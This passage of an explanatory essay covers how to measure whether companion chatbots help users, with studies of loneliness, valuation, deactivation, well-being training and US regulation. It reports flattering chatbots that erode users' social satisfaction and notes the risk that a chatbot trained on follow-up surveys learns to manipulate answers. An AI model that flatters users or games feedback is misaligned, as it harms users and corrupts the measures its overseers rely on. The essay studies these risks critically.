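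People with the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they did not spend less time with other people. People with the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while with the flattering AI the gap was 0.13 points. The researchers' analysis suggests that this smaller gap explains about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, though such an analysis can't establish the order of events.

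The effect is small, and the researchers treated social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm. Still, it complicates the 1981 finding that the more viewers thought a news programme gave them compared with its competitors, the more likely they were to choose it. A chatbot can gain that kind of advantage over a friend by serving people better, or by making a conversation with the friend seem like hard work. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a problem with an AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the flattering AI expected that being understood would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

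### What the television research still offers

Parasocial interaction, the feeling of knowing somebody on the screen, was one of the five gratifications in the 1980 news questionnaire. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl had described it in 1956 as "intimacy at a distance". So television researchers already had a way to ask people whether they wanted such a bond and, separately, whether they felt they had one. Both questions also make sense for a companion app.

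The original idea of parasocial interaction assumed a one-sided bond, because a newsreader can't answer a viewer. AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* explains that live streaming weakens this assumption, since the performer can reply to some of the audience's messages. A chatbot replies to every message, but Dora can't visit her companion in hospital or lend it money, so the relationship is still lopsided in ways that matter to some people. AURA Lab also suggests using engagement signals to measure the strength of a parasocial bond. Judging companion apps this way would be circular, because Dora's thirty logged hours would count as evidence of attachment without anyone asking her.

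In the 1980s, Alan Rubin distinguished ritualised from instrumental television use. Ritualised viewing is more passive, and people do it out of habit, to relax or to pass the time. In instrumental viewing, they look for particular content for a purpose. A person who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet is using it instrumentally, and a short session is probably a good sign. Dora's hour before bed is closer to ritual, so we can't learn much from the session's length about whether it went well.

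Television viewers often change programme when they switch between ritual and instrumental use, but chatbot users can switch from one message to the next. Shi and colleagues cite a large analysis of a Reddit forum on AI companionship, which suggests that many people come across emotional support while using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for other things. A survey that sorts people into ritual and instrumental users would misclassify many of them for half of their conversations.

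Questionnaires designed for older media can also miss new gratifications. Sundar and Limperos (2013), in *Uses and Grats 2.0*, noticed that studies of the internet kept finding much the same gratifications as studies of older media. They attributed this partly to researchers reusing questions written for those media, and partly to categories, such as "information-seeking", that were too broad to show the differences. They argued that features of a technology, including its interactivity, can create new needs and gratifications as well as serve existing needs.

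There is also evidence for continuity. Bondad-Brown, Rice and Pearce found that the basic motives for watching television also applied to videos that people share online, though their strength and influence differed. This doesn't refute Sundar and Limperos, because a study that measures only old motives can't detect new ones. A researcher studying chatbots might ask whether users enjoy having their half-formed ideas put into better words, which television can't do for them. If people come to want this only after experiencing it, a survey of what they seek before their first use will miss it too.

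### Prompts as a record of what people seek

Chatbot users type at least some of what they want as a conversation goes on, so researchers can sometimes see those wants change. Television viewing left no such record when, for example, someone turned on the news for company but ended up watching for information.

In the 28-day trial, Shi and colleagues had an AI classify the messages in this record for 13 kinds of behaviour. These included users seeking support or sharing a problem, and the chatbot validating feelings or expressing affection. After human annotators checked the classifiers, the researchers calculated how often each behaviour appeared in each person's conversations.

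People who sought support more often were more likely to prefer an AI for personal issues at the end of the month. An increase of one standard deviation in support seeking was associated with 1.85 times the odds of this preference, and the same increase in the chatbot's validation of feelings with 1.98 times the odds. These estimates control for people's initial preferences and assigned topics, but they are still correlations. People who are starting to like the chatbot will probably tell it more about their problems, which gives it more feelings to validate.

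Prompts can also be more specific than survey answers. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude for help with romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with requests such as "what should I say" and "give me the script". In a survey, these people might say they used it for relationship advice, but their prompts show that they wanted words to send.

But people don't type everything they want. Dora might ask the app about tomorrow's weather because she would like somebody to talk to, and her message would look like a request for information. The app's replies may also influence every prompt after the first. Suppose she asks for help wording a message to her sister, and the app writes one and then asks how she feels about their quarrel. Twenty turns later she is asking whether she is a good person. If someone asked her at the end of the evening what she had wanted, she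 might say reassurance, even though her first message shows that she wanted to contact her sister.

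## How to measure benefit alongside use

A user's first message is usually a better record of what they wanted than their answer after the session, but researchers could learn more by asking before the user opens the app. They could then log use, ask users what they got from it, and compare them with similar people who had no access. Most studies so far have done only one or two of these things.

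### A study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a companion app makes people less lonely. A workable study would go like this:

1. Recruit people who want a companion app but haven't used one. Ask how much they want each reward from it ("I want it to make me feel less lonely") on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately how much they expect to get. Measure their loneliness, general well-being and time with other people.
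2. Randomly give some of them the app now and ask the others to wait three months. If money allows, have a third group do something else, such as texting another person.
3. Log minutes and visits, and record whether the user or a notification started each visit. Ask the people without the app whether they are using another chatbot.
4. After a month, ask the app's users matched questions about what they got ("It makes me feel less lonely"). Ask everyone again what they want, and repeat the outcome measures in every group.
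5. Do all of this again at three months, just before the waiting group gets the app.
6. Compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who quit the app or never opened it.

Adjusting a company's logs for traits such as age and personality can't replace random assignment, because the logs don't record everything that affects both use and loneliness, such as a break-up. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, makes a similar point about using ordinary medical records to estimate the effects of statins, which lower cholesterol. Researchers can't tell from the records alone whether something important is missing.

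Step 6 matters because people who quit are often the ones the app suited least. If the researcher excludes them, the remaining users look better than the waiting group, which still contains people the app wouldn't have suited. Zhang and colleagues counted current use as zero for the 108 Character.AI users who had stopped by the second survey. They then repeated the analysis without those users, and their main conclusions held.

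Waiting can also change behaviour. If Dora knows she will get the app in March, she may not bother with the choir, and the app will then look better than it should. A comparison group that texts with people is a useful check on this, and is harder for the app to outperform.

### Why sought and obtained should stay separate

The researcher now has matched ratings of gratifications sought (GS) and obtained (GO), and it is tempting to subtract one from the other. Difference scores are often unreliable, but they also build in an assumption, as Edwards (2024), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, shows. Suppose the researcher predicts satisfaction from the difference:

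satisfaction = b₀ + b₁(GO − GS) = b₀ + b₁GO − b₁GS

This forces the two ratings to have equal and opposite weights. One more point of company obtained must raise satisfaction by exactly as much as one more point of company sought lowers it. That may be true, but the researcher has assumed it without checking. Polynomial regression gives each rating its own weight and adds their squares and their product:

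satisfaction = b₀ + b₁GO + b₂GS + b₃GO² + b₄(GO × GS) + b₅GS²

The product term, or interaction, lets the model account for a reward mattering more to people who wanted it. The squared terms account for curved relationships. For example, extra company may be welcome up to a point and tiresome after that.

Edwards tried this on 358 job seekers, who rated how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted, and how satisfied they were with the job. The table uses his estimated equation to predict satisfaction for four people. Both variety ratings are in points above or below the scale's midpoint.

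| Variety offered | Variety wanted | Difference | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 0 | 6.23 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 5.44 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 | 5.51 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 4.65 |

The people in the first two rows have the same difference score, although one is clearly more satisfied. Ignoring the sign would also give the last two the same score, although they differ by even more. The effect of added variety depended substantially on how much variety a person wanted. Raising a job's variety from the middle of the scale to one point above it increased predicted satisfaction by about 0.47 for someone who wanted one point more than the middle, but lowered it by 0.13 for someone who wanted one point less. Edwards notes that researchers who test the assumptions behind difference scores usually have to reject them.

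The same equation could predict chatbot users' loneliness at three months, with their loneliness at the start added as a predictor. But the weight on gratifications obtained still wouldn't measure benefit, because people who were going to recover anyway may credit the app. High ratings and falling loneliness would then go together even if the app did nothing.

Gratifications sought are more useful here because the researcher measured them before assigning anyone to a group. Suppose access to the app lowers loneliness by four points among people who badly wanted company but has no effect among people who were just curious. Both figures come from comparing randomised groups, so this would be good evidence that the app helps people who seek company from it.

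### A product test with numbers

A hypothetical company tests a new version of its companion app for eight weeks. It randomly assigns 1,000 people to the old version, 1,000 to the new one and 1,000 to no access.

| Measure | Old version | New version | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 20 | 26 | – |
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | – |
| Loneliness at the start (0–100) | 55 | 55 | 55 |
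| Loneliness after eight weeks | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The last column shows that people without the app improved just as much as the new version's users, so there is no sign that either version reduced loneliness. The other measures could not have shown this. Use rose by 30% with the new version, which would look like a clear success on its own, and the ratings suggest that people like it slightly more. A survey of its users before and after would find them three points less lonely, which could be mistaken for an effect of the app.

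The company should first check whether average minutes rose just because light users left, as could happen with XiaoIce's turns per session. If the new version drove away the lightest 250 of 1,000 users, who averaged two minutes a day, the average would rise from 20 minutes to 26 without anyone using the app more. Counting users who quit as zero minutes prevents this.

The loneliness result is also uncertain, even though the three scores are identical. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 1.8 points, so the new version might make people slightly more or less lonely. The uncertainty grows if people don't stick to their groups. If 90% of those given the new version use it, while 20% of the no-access group find a rival chatbot, the assignment changes whether people use a companion for only about 70 in every 100. The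 margin of error on the effect for those people is about 1.8 ÷ 0.7, or 2.6 points.

The average change could also be zero if half the users improved by five points and half worsened by five. If the company asked users at the start what they were seeking, it could look for this by comparing those who sought companionship with those who sought entertainment.

The test doesn't show that the new version is bad, either. People who wanted entertainment may have got six more minutes of it a day, and many good products don't reduce loneliness. Over eight weeks, the extra time adds up to five or six hours, which is no great loss if people would have spent them watching television but could be if they would have spent them with friends. From these results, the company could reasonably say that people use the new version more and like it about as much as the old one, but not that the app relieves loneliness.

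### Regret and the price of giving it up

A full trial is slow, so between trials companies may want a quicker measure, such as asking people a week later whether they regret the time they spent or a decision they made with the chatbot's help. The impulse has passed by then, so the answer can reflect the preferences of the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. This works best when people can see how things turned out, as when someone sends a message that Claude wrote and wishes they hadn't. It works badly when the chatbot has changed the standard people judge by, since a person who still believes a false theory won't regret having learned it. Some people also feel guilty about harmless pleasures. Comparing regret between people randomly assigned to two versions of the chatbot would help correct for guilt, which should be similar in both groups, but not for false beliefs.

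Economists more often ask how much they would have to pay people to give up a product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each of about 1,900 American users a single random amount between $1 and $500 to go without all AI chatbots for a month. They estimated that half of users would accept about $11, based on the share who accepted each amount. The mean was $124.50, because a minority wanted far more, and 12% turned down even $500. Across 115 million users, the mean adds up to $172 billion a year.

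This method puts a value on things that an outcome questionnaire might miss, such as an easier working day. It also suggests that chatbots are becoming more valuable to people, since the main estimate of the median was only about $3 in July 2025. But the offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to go without anything.

Researchers can attach real consequences to such answers. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) describes a survey about Instagram in which one respondent in 150 could receive up to $150 for deactivating it for a month. For AI subscriptions, *PRISM-X* (2026) used a rule that gives participants a reason to state their true valuation. They stated the most they would pay for a week's access, and if that was at least what the service cost to provide, they got it at the cost price. Suppose a week is worth $5 to Dora. If she bids $2 and the cost is $3, she misses a week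 she would have been happy to buy at that price. If she bids $10 and the cost is $8, she pays $3 more than the week is worth to her.

People think more carefully about how much they want a service when real money is at stake, but they can want it without benefiting from it. Someone who can't get to sleep without a companion app may demand $500 to give it up, and so may someone whose life it has improved. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, frequency of use was the strongest predictor of the price people demanded, which one would expect whether frequent users gain more or are more dependent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimate isn't a full account of welfare and leaves out effects such as "digital addiction".

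### Paying people to stop

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay people to stop using a service and measure what happens. Most of these experiments follow the model of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), in which a randomly chosen group deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who stopped spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. Their subjective well-being rose. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

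After the experiment, those people used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. So the price someone demands for giving up a product can depend on whether they have recently gone without it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual estimates may overstate what consumers gain. The $172 billion figure could be too high for the same reason, but in the studies described here, nobody repeated the valuation question after a break from chatbots.

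The closest equivalent for chatbots is the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, which found slightly less loneliness among people who gave up AI assistants. The comparison group also gave up AI, but only for a day, so that both groups felt they were taking part in the same kind of study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices. Of those who finished the two-week break, 81% had kept to it fully.

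The trial also admitted only people who would stop for $40 a week, so it probably missed the most attached users. About 14% of the long-break group did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the long break earned a bonus of $80 and the short one $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the long-break group could appear less lonely by comparison even if the break helped no one. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but weighting can only correct for characteristics they measured.

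The trial also tested whether heavy users gained most from stopping. Daily minutes had no relationship with the drop in loneliness, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer saw a larger drop. In this trial, daily minutes would not have helped a company identify the users who gained most from stopping.

Two weeks after the break, the long-break group reported using AI considerably less than the other group. But among people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not clearly differ in messages, sessions or minutes. Both findings could be right, because the records leave out other assistants and people who declined to share. Still, the discrepancy is a good reason to log use rather than rely on memory.

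Quitting a chatbot doesn't fully undo the effects of starting to use one. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues for help, and two weeks may be too short to get it back. Deactivation can show Dora what would probably happen if she took a break now, but researchers need the trial with new users to learn whether people like her should download the app in the first place.

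### Training chatbots for well-being

A company that can measure well-being could also try to improve it directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Position* (August 2026) that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would opt in to this mode and could also choose a role for the chatbot, such as a "concierge" that does what they ask or a "coach" that challenges them. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising.

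Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, and the user would probably rate it well every time. Repeated for weeks, it may keep the user from facing the truth, but ratings of single replies would not show that.

Well-being changes slowly, but training needs frequent feedback. Anderson and colleagues propose three kinds of signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's perspective. For the second, a company could train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, preferring those that people later regret less. For evaluation, they suggest voluntary follow-up surveys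 days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Many people will find this paternalistic, since a user who asks for comfort may not want a lecture. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, get a short reason whenever the chatbot disagreed, and be free to overrule it or switch it off. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Their reply answers most of the objection, but the people who most enjoy flattery seem least likely to switch on a coach, so an optional mode would leave most companion apps as they are. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled AIs, more than half preferred to keep using the flattering one.

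The paternalism objection applies much less to measurement alone. A company can find out whether its app affects loneliness without changing the app's replies, and then tell users what it found.

Privacy is a more practical concern, as few people want a companion app to keep a file on their mental health. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They also point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. Sampling would reduce the number of people who need to answer. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes roughly 1,600 people in each, or about 0.3% of a company's users if it has a million. An outside researcher could hold the answers and give the company only averages.

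Those 3,200 people may not be typical, though. Voluntary surveys miss people who are too unhappy, busy or annoyed to answer, and random assignment doesn't correct this bias if one version of the product makes people more willing to reply. Paying everyone the same amount, following up with people who quit, and counting concrete events such as dinners eaten alone would reduce the bias but not remove it.

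Training on the surveys would worsen the problem. A chatbot rewarded when users give favorable answers could learn to change how users answer instead of how they live, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Keeping some outcomes out of training permanently would be safer still, because they would remain an independent check.

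People also disagree about what well-being is. Some define it as pleasant feelings, while others follow Aristotle and care more about whether a person is living well, which can be uncomfortable. Anderson and colleagues don't choose between these views. That seems right for measurement, because a study can report several outcomes separately and let readers weigh them. The Facebook experiment left people happier and less informed. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people became less lonely, but their emotional state and overall well-being did not clearly change. A single combined score would have hidden both results.

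### What regulators ask companies to report

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. The Commission used its power to study an industry without bringing a case. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not require them to publish their answers or keep measuring afterwards.

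A month later, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) went further. The law, now in force, requires companion chatbot operators to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and the state will publish data from the reports.

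A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it can rise when more users are in distress, when the app gains users, or when it gets better at noticing distress. An earlier draft of the law would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. A second analysis from the Legislature describes independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive engagement. The final law includes none of these measures.

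Some of those ideas returned in Adam's Law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 with other bills on children's internet use, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 companies that let children use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version. Default settings will limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day and turn off push notifications, and only a parent can change them. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

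The law also requires independent child safety audits. According to the CalMatters summary (2026), the state's Attorney General can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore learn little from it.

Twelve states, including California, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Most also restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as points and rewards. More laws may follow, since states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, according to the Future of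 Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

Neither California law requires a company to find out whether its product leaves users better off than they would be without it. Adam's Law comes closest with its risk assessments, but these cover harms to children, and a company may rely entirely on public benchmarks if it justifies doing so. Such benchmarks typically test a chatbot's replies rather than their effects on users. The time limits also rely on an engagement metric, treating minutes as a sign of danger. That is a sensible precaution for children while better evidence is missing, but it doesn't distinguish an hour spent practising for a difficult talk with a parent from an hour spent avoiding one.
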